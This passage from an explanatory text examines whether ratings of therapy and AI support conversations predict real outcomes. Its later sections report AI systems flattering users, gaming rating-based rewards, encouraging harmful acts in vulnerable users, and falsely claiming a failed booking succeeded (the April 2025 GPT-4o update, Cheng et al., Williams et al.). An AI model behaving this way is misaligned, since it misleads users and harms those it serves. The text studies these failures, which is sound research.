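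Researchers disagree about how the programme could have done harm. Zane (2016) reviews the explanations and notes that many differences between the groups were small, but larger for boys who got more frequent or longer help. More help may have caused more harm, as a higher dose of a drug can cause worse side effects. But nobody assigned the amount of help at random, and counsellors may have spent more time on boys who were already in trouble.

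McCord eventually blamed the summer camps, where boys with few adults around could have taught each other bad habits. Counsellors chose who went, so the boys at camp may have been more troubled to begin with. If McCord was right, though, it would explain why the men were so grateful to a programme that harmed them. Their counsellors may have been as kind and useful as they remembered, while the harm came from other boys at camps they had probably enjoyed.

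Satisfied clients of a therapy do tend to be those who improved more, so Ring goes too far in concluding that testimonials for a treatment are worthless. But the men in this study couldn't judge how their lives compared with those of similar boys who had no counsellor. Many of them credited the programme with keeping them out of trouble when it had not reduced crime, so the disagreement about whether it did harm hardly affects this point.

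The case differs from psychotherapy because the boys hadn't asked for treatment, most had no disorder to treat, and they gave their opinions as men, thirty years later. A client who rates last week's session doesn't have to remember as far back, but is no better able to tell how they would feel after a different therapy.

### One session after a trauma

Psychological debriefing is closer to ordinary therapy and usually consists of a single session, soon after a frightening event, in which the person goes through what happened and how they felt. In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned burn patients to receive a debriefing or not. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others.

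The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, so the session may not account for the whole difference. But a second trial also found harm. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*, followed people injured in road accidents for three years. Debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, pain and trouble functioning. Patients with severe early symptoms tended to stay ill if they were debriefed but recovered if they were not.

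Both trials show how easily a harmful treatment could earn good reviews. Nearly three-quarters of the debriefed burn patients did not have the disorder after thirteen months. A patient who was badly shaken, talked to a kind professional and then felt better could sincerely recommend the session to others. We know that more people recovered without the session only because the trial had a comparison group. Both trials tested one early session, so they don't show that therapy is harmful for people who are still ill months later.

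### Trials with ratings in both arms

Testing whether ratings are a valid surrogate for outcomes requires studies that compare two active treatments and use the same questionnaire for both. The studies of the youth programme and debriefing can't be used because people in their control groups had no counsellor or session to rate.

In *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Çınaroğlu, Yılmazer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 adults in Istanbul with generalised anxiety disorder (constant, uncontrollable worry) to one of the two therapies or to a waiting list. Each therapy consisted of 12 weekly video sessions. At the end, clients in both therapy groups filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory, scored here from 1 to 7.

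| Result | Psychoanalytic therapy | CBT | Difference between therapies (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance at the end | 5.92 | 5.87 | 0.08 in favour of psychoanalytic therapy |
| Fall in anxiety (scale of 0 to 63) | 14.5 | 16.3 | 0.21 in favour of CBT |
| Fall in depression (scale of 0 to 63) | 9.8 | 11.2 | 0.13 in favour of CBT |

The therapy with the higher alliance ratings had the worse outcomes, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in anxiety runs from 0.43 standard deviations in favour of psychoanalytic therapy to 0.86 in favour of CBT. A trial would need nearly 400 clients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

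The trial also can't show that equal alliances lead to equal outcomes. On a graph of the difference in outcomes (ΔO) against the difference in ratings (ΔR), its point is near zero on both axes, so either a steep or a flat line could pass close to it. To learn whether the alliance is a good surrogate for outcome, researchers need to compare treatments whose alliances clearly differ.

Two features of the trial make even this point hard to interpret. The researchers delivered the therapy themselves, two in each arm, so any difference between the therapies could be due to differences between the four therapists. They also measured the alliance only after treatment, which is too late for it to serve as a surrogate. They had registered satisfaction as an outcome as well, but reported no figure for it in their results section.

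In other comparisons, the better-rated treatment also had the better outcome. In the trial by Bambling and colleagues, this was treatment by supervised therapists. In Kaptchuk's study, warm acupuncturists brought more relief than silent ones, and patients would presumably have rated them higher.

In both studies, the treatment itself stayed much the same, and the researchers changed how well practitioners were supported or how they behaved towards patients. In such comparisons, relationship ratings are reasonably likely to be higher in the more effective arm. This is less likely when the treatments differ in what clients must do, as in the invented example, because clients may rate the harder treatment lower for the same demands that make it help.

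The large alliance meta-analyses can't show how far this holds, because they pool correlations among clients within each study, and the same kind of evidence existed for the extra heartbeats. A meta-analysis of differences between treatment arms would need enough trials that measured both the alliance and symptoms, and these may be as scarce as they were in the supervision review by Schreyer and colleagues.

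## Ratings and outcomes when software scores or holds the conversation

Studies of the alliance are usually small, partly because someone has to collect the ratings or listen to the tapes. Software can score every transcript a service has stored, so researchers can study thousands of clients at once. Software can also hold the conversation, with no therapist involved. In both cases, high scores are useful only if they predict better outcomes.

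### Satisfaction and symptoms in text counselling

Talkspace is a company whose clients and therapists write to each other through an app. Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, analysed 20.6 million messages from 166,644 of its clients and their 4,973 licensed therapists. A neural network sorted the messages by what the therapist was doing and what the conversation was about. The researchers then tested how well all these categories together accounted for three results:

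| Result | Multiple R | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with treatment | .46 | 21% |
| Number of weeks in counselling | .43 | 18% |
| Change in depression (PHQ-8) | .13 | 2% |

Multiple R is the correlation between the actual result and the best prediction from all the categories combined. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts.

The content of the messages explained about twelve times as much of the variance in satisfaction as in symptom change. Software comparing two clients' messages would pick the more satisfied client about 65% of the time but the more improved one only about 54%.

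Symptom change is harder to predict partly because it contains the measurement error of two questionnaires, but that error can't explain most of the gap. Even if it made up half the variance in symptom change, correcting for it would raise the correlation of .13 only to about .18.

The messages also come from whole courses of treatment, so clients wrote some of them after they had improved. The .13 therefore measures the association between content and improvement, and predictions from only the first few weeks of messages could be weaker.

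Clients whose therapists did more supportive counselling had better outcomes. Talkspace's clinical research director, Derrick Hull, summed up the study for Fierce Healthcare as "happier care, longer care, better care". The first two claims have much stronger support than the third. Hull is one of the study's nine authors, and six others work for Lyssn.io, which sells software for evaluating therapy. Both companies would gain from showing that software can recognise good counselling, so their interests are unlikely to explain the low figure for symptoms.

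Some services want to predict satisfaction for its own sake. Hornstein, Lueken and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction With Chat-Counseling at a 24/7 Chat Hotline for the Youth*, trained software on about 140,000 messages from 2,609 young people and their feedback. They propose using such software for evaluation and quality control, which could help a hotline find conversations that left someone annoyed or unheard. But if the Talkspace pattern also holds for the hotline, a counsellor could raise predicted satisfaction without doing much to relieve the young person's symptoms.

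### Techniques, questions and empathy

Software can also count specific things therapists do, which gives a clinic something more practical to teach. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* mentions an analysis of 90,000 hours of internet-delivered CBT with 17,000 patients, as an alternative to the enormous work of having experts rate videotapes.

*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, a review, summarises research by Ewbank and colleagues, which found that patients were more likely to improve when therapists spent more time on cognitive and behavioural techniques. Some talk unrelated to treatment, such as greetings, can be important, but too much of it was associated with worse outcomes. Patients who said they wanted to change or were committed to changing were also more likely to improve.

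The last finding makes the others harder to interpret. A patient who is ready to change gives the therapist more chances to use techniques, while one who is reluctant or in crisis may keep changing the subject. Small talk could then be a sign that treatment is going badly rather than the cause. Still, the result agrees with Feeley and colleagues' finding about concrete techniques in a much smaller study.

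The results for empathy are less encouraging. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, studied 610 clients and 48 therapists at an American university counselling centre. Software transcribed 2,974 recorded sessions and measured three skills:

- empathy, as a score from 1 to 5 for the whole session
- open questions, which a client can't answer with just yes or no
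- reflections, in which the therapist restates what the client said, sometimes adding meaning or emphasis

Clients completed a distress questionnaire at the start of treatment and again before it ended. The researchers separated differences between therapists from differences between clients of the same therapist, as Baldwin and colleagues did in their study of the alliance.

Therapists who generally asked more open questions and used more reflections had clients who improved more. But when a therapist used these skills more with one client than with another, that client did not improve more. For reflections that added meaning, Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of −.10 between therapists (95% interval −.19 to −.01) and .01 within therapists (−.06 to .08). A negative coefficient means less distress at the end. Empathy scores did not significantly predict improvement at either level.

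This may mean that drawing out a client's experience helps more than sounding warm, or that the software measured empathy badly. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's in 85% of sessions, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale is so short. A program that gave every session a 3 would be within one point whenever the human rater chose 2, 3 or 4.

The software also worked from words alone, so tone of voice couldn't affect the score. About 30% of the words in the transcripts were wrong, which affected the scoring of open questions least. The software's agreement with human raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .83 for open questions but only .61 for reflections, so the true link between reflections and outcome may be stronger than the study shows.

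The software also gave therapists lower empathy scores with clients who had started out more distressed than their other clients. It may be harder to convey understanding to a distressed client, or the software may have given lower scores to sessions full of distress. Either way, ranking a clinic's therapists on these scores would disadvantage those with the most distressed clients. Four of the eight authors own shares in Lyssn.io, a company that scores such skills, but finding no link with empathy doesn't help the company.

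Readers also have to check what a study means by "outcome". In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen (2026) used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to score about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. The scores covered therapists' empathy and exploration, rapport, and three "client outcomes": how much clients disclosed during sessions, how much negative emotion they directed at themselves, and how much they directed at others. These measures could help explain how therapy works, but they don't show whether clients were less depressed a month later.

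### Estimating a client's alliance rating

Clinics can ask clients to rate the alliance, but many clients don't return the form. An AI judge, a language model that scores a conversation in place of a human rater, could fill in the missing ratings.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built such a judge from 793 sessions of text counselling in China. The 82 clients had rated each session on the 12-item Working Alliance Inventory. For every rating, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drafted an explanation citing evidence from the conversation, and one of two experienced counsellors corrected it. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1, to predict and explain the ratings. They tested it only on clients whose sessions they had left out of the training data.

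The table compares several sources of estimates with clients' own ratings:

| Who or what estimated the rating | r for goals | r for tasks | r for bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counsellor who held the session | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1 before training | .24 | .36 | .26 |
| GPT-4o | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .42 | .49 | .40 |
| CARE | .52 | .50 | .46 |

CARE agreed with clients better than their own counsellors did, which is easier than it sounds because counsellors and clients often disagree about the alliance. Training on explanations as well as ratings helped, since a version trained on the ratings alone reached .45, .45 and .44. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with no special training, were almost as good as CARE on tasks. Newer, stronger models may do better.

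A correlation shows whether a judge puts sessions in roughly the right order, but not whether its scores are close to the client's. To measure closeness, the researchers averaged the squared differences between the judge's estimates and the clients' ratings. If the client gives a 3 and the judge estimates 4, the squared error is 1. The first row below shows the error, calculated from the spread of the ratings, from ignoring the conversation and guessing the average rating every time.

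| Estimate | Error for goals | Error for tasks | Error for bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average rating, every time | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| CARE | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| The counsellor | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

On goals and tasks, CARE barely did better than guessing the average. GPT-4o did worse. This can happen even when a judge's scores correlate reasonably well with clients' ratings, if the scores are consistently too high or too low. CARE could still help a supervisor choose which of fifty sessions to read first, but its estimates are not accurate enough to replace the client's own ratings.

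The correlations pool about ten sessions from each client, so it is also unclear how much of the agreement reflects what happened in a particular session. If most of the variance in the ratings comes from stable differences between clients, as in the Filipino study, a judge could reach a correlation of .5 by giving higher scores to clients who generally give high ratings, even if its scores did not drop in the week a client lost confidence in the therapist. Researchers could test this by correlating the judge's scores with how far each rating falls above or below that client's own average.

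Li and colleagues examined cases where CARE was wrong. One client arrived late and left early, but CARE gave a high score for respect because the client's messages were polite. Another client began by praising earlier sessions, then gave shorter and shorter replies and stopped taking part, but CARE gave the praise too much weight. Both errors came from treating pleasant words as a sign of a good alliance. Therapists would most want a warning about clients like these, who are polite but withdrawing from therapy.

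### Checking the judge against how clients do later

Li and colleagues don't report how CARE's scores relate to later symptoms. They rely on earlier research that links clients' ratings with outcomes, but CARE's scores could still predict outcomes only weakly. Suppose the scores correlate .50 with clients' ratings, and clients' ratings correlate .22 with outcome, as early ratings do. If the scores capture nothing else related to outcome, their correlation with it will be .50 × .22 = .11, which explains about 1% of the variance. The true figure could be higher if transcripts contain signs of progress that clients' ratings miss.

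An earlier study, *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), came closer to a direct test. It used GPT-4 to score the alliance in sessions between nine counsellors and 82 clients, apparently the same clients as in the CARE study. GPT-4 received detailed descriptions of each score and had to give evidence from the conversation.

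A psychologist and two specialists in language technology, who had all helped write those descriptions, scored 79 sessions for comparison. GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of .50 with theirs. The researchers then used GPT-4 to score the remaining 780 or so.

Before each session, clients rated their well-being since the last one on a version of the Outcome Rating Scale, so the researchers could compare GPT-4's alliance score for one session with the client's rating before the next. The total alliance score correlated at .25 with physical and mental well-being, .34 with close relationships, .31 with social life and .32 with overall condition. Sessions from the same client are not independent, but even if we count only the 82 clients, the .32 correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval about .11 to .50).

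These figures are higher than the .22 for early ratings by clients, but they don't show that GPT-4 predicts improvement better than clients do, because the researchers compared its scores with how well clients were, not with how much they had changed. Marta's Outcome Rating Scale total, for example, was 25 before session 7 and 27 before session 8. If a judge had given session 7 a high score because she sounded cheerful and cooperative, that score would have seemed to predict her good result a week later, although she had been nearly as well before the session started. A fairer test would adjust for the earlier total, as the session-by-session models of the alliance do.

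The bond score also had a higher correlation with clients' overall condition (.34) than the goal and task scores did (both .27). In internet-based treatments, by contrast, bond is the weakest predictor when clients rate the alliance themselves. GPT-4's instructions may partly explain this. They mention gratitude and praise as signs of a strong bond, and people who feel well probably express both more easily, so GPT-4 may have partly measured the client's mood.

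Neither study of alliance judges compares the judge's scores with a symptom questionnaire at the end of treatment. The clients would not have been ideal for this comparison, because the 2024 study had excluded people with severe symptoms. Services that store both transcripts and symptom scores, such as Talkspace, may already have the data for such a test. Researchers could score only the first three sessions, adjust for starting symptoms and early improvement, and check whether the scores predict later improvement.

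Li and colleagues also showed GPT-4's explanations to the two counsellors who had most trouble building alliances. On a scale of 1 to 5, the counsellors' ratings averaged 3.43 for how much the feedback helped them understand the alliance and 3.74 for how willing they were to change their approach. The researchers call this a small proof of concept. It doesn't show that the counsellors changed or that their clients noticed any difference.

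### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

When software holds the conversation, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of it and keep everything else the same. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 adults in the UK in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

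Participants chose a topic (health, career or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. Most then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal problem. A control group talked with it about a hobby or interest instead. Everyone completed questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and social life before the conversation, right after it and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

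| Result | Personal advice compared with hobbies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share who said they had followed the advice | 16 percentage points higher (75.6% and 59.5%) | 10 to 22 points |
| Well-being right after the conversation | 0.09 lower | 0.15 to 0.03 lower |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | 0.02 lower | 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher |

The control group could follow advice too, because GPT-4o offered suggestions even in conversations about hobbies.

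Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues describe this in one place as a drop from discussing problems and in another as a lift from discussing hobbies, and the difference fits either description. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the interval is compatible with only a very small lasting benefit of advice over small talk.

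A few weeks later, neither version had left people better off than the other, so two convenient early measures would have been misleading. A company would have preferred the version about hobbies if it had asked people how they felt when the conversation ended, and the version about personal problems if it had counted how many people acted on the advice.

Both groups in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the conversation itself helped. But the hobby group is a more demanding comparison than a waiting list, which a chatbot may beat just because of attention, novelty or a pleasant chat. Both groups got those, and the personal advice added no measurable benefit.

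### People who followed the advice

Participants who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. This difference was slightly larger in the hobby group (0.17 at follow-up) than among all participants (0.11), so finding it among people who discussed a problem does not by itself show that the advice worked.

Taking up a suggested hobby could well cheer someone up. Alternatively, people who were ready to change something may have both followed the advice and felt better for other reasons. Luettgau and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people tend to report whatever they think a study expects of them.

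The participants' own judgements of the advice followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. This was true both for advice on personal matters, such as marriage, and for advice on hobbies, such as model trains. On average, people in these two topic groups found the advice equally helpful.

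The researchers also varied whether they told GPT-4o to emphasise safety, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether they had it use the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Only using this personal information made a difference. With it, 77.7% of participants followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even so, people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

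Right after the conversation, participants rated the advice on several qualities. Those who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, and so were those who found it surprising. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not predict whether people followed it. People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them more, as scored from the transcripts by another language model. The researchers found this link only after breaking down an overall score for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) that had shown no clear effect, so the finding needs to be replicated.

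Participants followed advice almost as readily when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that the scoring software classed as high-stakes, and 62% did so for problems they described as very severe. But people do reject some chatbot advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models that builds on this trial, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI system justified it badly.

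About 6% to 8% of participants in each group got noticeably worse on a short test of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rates were similar whatever people had talked about, so there is no sign that discussing personal problems caused the decline. Without a control group, the decline could have looked like harm caused by the chatbot.

The trial tested one short conversation in people from the general population, most of whom didn't need treatment, so they had less room to improve than Marta did. It can't show what months of conversations would do for someone with depression, or how well a chatbot designed for therapy would work. Two authors list an affiliation with Limbic AI, which develops AI for mental health care. The company might gain from a finding that a general-purpose chatbot brings no lasting benefit, but the random assignment and large sample make the result hard to dismiss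 on those grounds.

### A judge that screens for harm

The trial also used an AI judge to check each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it. If the judge flagged a message as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages afterwards and judged that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages.

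To train the judge, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate about 6,700 pieces of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). On new examples, the judge separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. But that test excluded advice rated in the middle of the scale, and the researchers had already removed the examples on which the experts disagreed most. The judge's accuracy was 70% when it had to choose the exact level of harm.

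The experts' agreement beyond chance was only slight to fair, ranging from .11 to .35 across subjects, where 1 would be perfect. A judge trained on such ratings can learn to recognise advice that nearly every professional would reject. For borderline advice, such as whether to confront a parent or leave a job, there may be no agreed answer to learn, and the 96% figure doesn't apply. The filter checked whether the advice was safe, not whether it helped. Almost all of the advice passed, but the people who received it were no better off three weeks later than those who had talked about their hobbies.

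## Using ratings of support conversations to train AI models

In the advice trial, an AI judge held back messages it classed as harmful, but GPT-4o itself stayed the same. Developers can also use scores from judges or users to train a model. A weak link between ratings and outcomes is more dangerous in this use, because training strengthens anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps the user.

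### How ratings become a training signal

Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that she skipped her homework again and feels useless. One reply might say that she has had a hard week and can forget about the homework. Another might ask what made it hard to start and suggest a smaller first step. Developers can turn people's opinions of such replies into a change in the model in three steps:

1. Users or AI judges score a large number of replies. They may press a thumbs-up button, give a mark from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two replies.
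2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those scores from the text. It can then score millions of replies that nobody has rated.
3. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and the reward model scores them. A training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Repeating the third step many times is a form of reinforcement learning. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

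Reward models often learn from pairs too. The usual formula is

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reply that excuses Marta from her homework scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the excuse. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores rank replies but don't show whether even the best one helps.

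### Choosing the best of 16 replies

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write 16 replies and send only the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores also correlate with outcome at r, the expected gain in outcome is 1.77 × r standard deviations.

| Correlation borrowed from psychotherapy | r | Expected gain from the best of 16 |
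|---|---|---|
| Alliance, overall average in 2018 | .278 | 0.49 |
| Alliance in internet-based treatment | .21 | 0.37 |
| Bond subscale in internet-based treatment | .12 | 0.21 |

Even the smallest of these gains would be worth a few seconds of computing. But the calculation assumes that the correlation r applies to replies, that better-rated replies cause better outcomes, and that the relation is linear across the whole rating scale. The psychotherapy studies don't establish any of this for a chatbot.

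The correlations in the table come from comparing different clients, but a reward model compares replies to the same client. If the whole correlation of .21 arose because cheerful, well-prepared clients both give high ratings and recover quickly, choosing the best-rated of 16 replies to Marta would have an expected gain of zero, because it wouldn't change what kind of client she is. If half of the correlation came from such differences between clients and the rest was causal, the expected gain would be about 0.19 instead of 0.37.

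Comparing a client with themselves is closer to what training does than comparing different clients. In the large session-by-session analysis, a one-unit rise in the alliance preceded a 0.065-unit drop in symptoms, where units are relative to the client's own usual variation. If that coefficient is causal, choosing the session with the strongest alliance out of 16 possible sessions would reduce symptoms by about 0.12 units. For Marta, whose PHQ-9 score varied by about 3 points, that is a third of a point.

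The gain also depends on which standard deviation we use. The relevant one measures how much Marta's own outcome would vary with the reply she received, and it is probably far smaller than the standard deviation between clients. Final scores on the Beck Depression Inventory might have a standard deviation of 10 points between clients, and 0.49 of that is almost 5 points, which is too much to expect from one message in a course of several hundred.

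Finally, a linear trend can't extend beyond the questionnaire's maximum score. In the Chinese counselling sessions that Li and colleagues used to build their alliance judge, clients' bond ratings averaged 4.07 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. A rating 1.77 standard deviations above average would be 5.7, which is above the maximum, so several of the 16 replies might tie at 5.

### Why harder training can make outcomes worse

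Ratings can predict outcomes among ordinary replies but fail to do so among the highest-rated ones. Suppose one reply in a hundred is flattery, which always gets the top rating but leaves the client 0.5 standard deviations worse off. Among all other replies, higher ratings go with better outcomes, with a correlation of .21. The table shows how outcomes change as the chatbot chooses from more replies.

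| Replies to choose from | Chance of choosing flattery | Expected change in outcome (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.19 better |
| 16 | 15% | 0.24 better |
| 100 | 63% | 0.12 worse |
| 500 | 99% | 0.49 worse |

The average rating of the chosen reply rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress. Checking the correlation before training would hardly help, because if flattery scored four standard deviations above average, the correlation across all replies would be about .18 instead of .21.

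Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone writing out 500 replies. Each round of training makes the highest-rated kind of reply more common in the next, so a habit that began as one reply in a hundred can become the usual response. The numbers are invented, and flattery might be rarer or less harmful than in this example. But some replies are bound to please people more than they help, and selecting more strongly for high ratings makes the model more likely to produce them.

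### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Four days later, the company started to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks the update came to behave this way.

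OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

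OpenAI relied on ratings again when it decided whether to release the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

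This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from the account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. But OpenAI still describes user feedback as often useful, so it had little reason to blame that feedback if it thought something else was responsible.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people come to regret trusting a flattering model, but not if they stay grateful, as many men from the Cambridge-Somerville programme did for thirty years.

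### Flattering replies that people rate highly

Experiments can test directly whether people prefer replies that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first examined how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done. Across requests for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

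Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in their 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half used a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half used a version instructed to treat those actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

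| Answer after the conversation | Sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 higher | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 0.61 higher | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 1.03 higher | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.49 lower | 0.75 to 0.22 lower |

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the instructions caused these differences. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. If repairing the relationship was the better course, this is the kind of reversal the surrogate test is meant to catch, and training on the quality ratings would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

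In this experiment, it is less certain whether repairing the relationship was the better choice, because participants described their own conflicts and nobody heard the other side. The other two experiments asked participants to imagine they had written a post from the Reddit forum. The posts were lightly edited, and readers had agreed that the writers were at fault. In these experiments, 75% of participants who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. Participants again rated the sycophantic replies higher for quality.

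A good therapist would rarely tell a client that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. The experiments also had no neutral version, so the results may reflect people's dislike of disapproval more than their enjoyment of praise. The study measured intentions within minutes and did not track whether anyone later apologised or became more or less depressed.

Ratings may depend partly on who people think wrote the reply. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI system had. The wording was identical, but participants rated the advice 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. The AI label lowered their trust in the adviser but made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their judgement.

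### Training on simulated users

Neither OpenAI's account nor these experiments isolate what happens when a developer trains a model on user ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because using real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama 3, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of the model played most of the users and supplied the ratings.

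In the conversations modelled on therapy, simulated users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and sometimes advised users on how to do these things. Its earlier safety training didn't protect it against the bad feedback. The researchers had designed the users to reward harmful replies, so the result doesn't show how often real people would.

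In a more worrying version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The conversation gave the model some background on each user, and the 2% came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others sensible advice. This maximised ratings because it pleased both groups. In a service with 100,000 users, 2% would be 2,000 people, yet the average conversation would look fine.

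Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the data often reduced the behaviour but sometimes made it subtler. In one task, the model was supposed to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the judge filtered the data, the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

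Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little difference between the models before and after training. The models were small ones from 2024, and the researchers found similar effects in several others, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Newer models may be less affected by such training, but they may also be better at identifying which users will reward which behavior.

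### Counselling models trained for preference or empathy

Researchers have trained models for supportive conversation on scores of this kind. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) collected more than 26,000 client messages from existing data sets and had four language models answer each one. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, safety, encouraging clients to explore their feelings and supporting their autonomy. The researchers averaged the seven scores and used pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point.

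Two professional therapists checked 200 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 184 cases and the other in 170. That is good agreement, but the pairs had clearly different scores by design. A trained model produces mostly high-scoring replies, and this check didn't test the harder task of choosing between two of those.

The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 in repeated rounds. In each round, it wrote eight replies to a message, a reward model ranked them, and training pushed the model towards the best and away from the worst. GPT-4o rated the trained model's replies better than its own 87% of the time. This fell to 77% when the model had to keep its replies about as long as GPT-4o's, so some of the advantage had come from length. GPT-4o had also supplied the original scores, and it used the same principles to judge the final comparison. Because the client messages came from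 stored collections, the researchers could not ask the clients whether the replies had helped.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model to improve a user's mood over a whole conversation. A second language model simulated a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100. Training raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%.

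The same language model played the users in training and in the main test, so the trained model may partly have learned to suit that simulator. In everyday chat, its score rose only from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion score agrees with a questionnaire about relationships. But even a perfectly accurate score would measure mood at the end of a conversation. In the advice trial, a difference in well-being at that point disappeared within three weeks.

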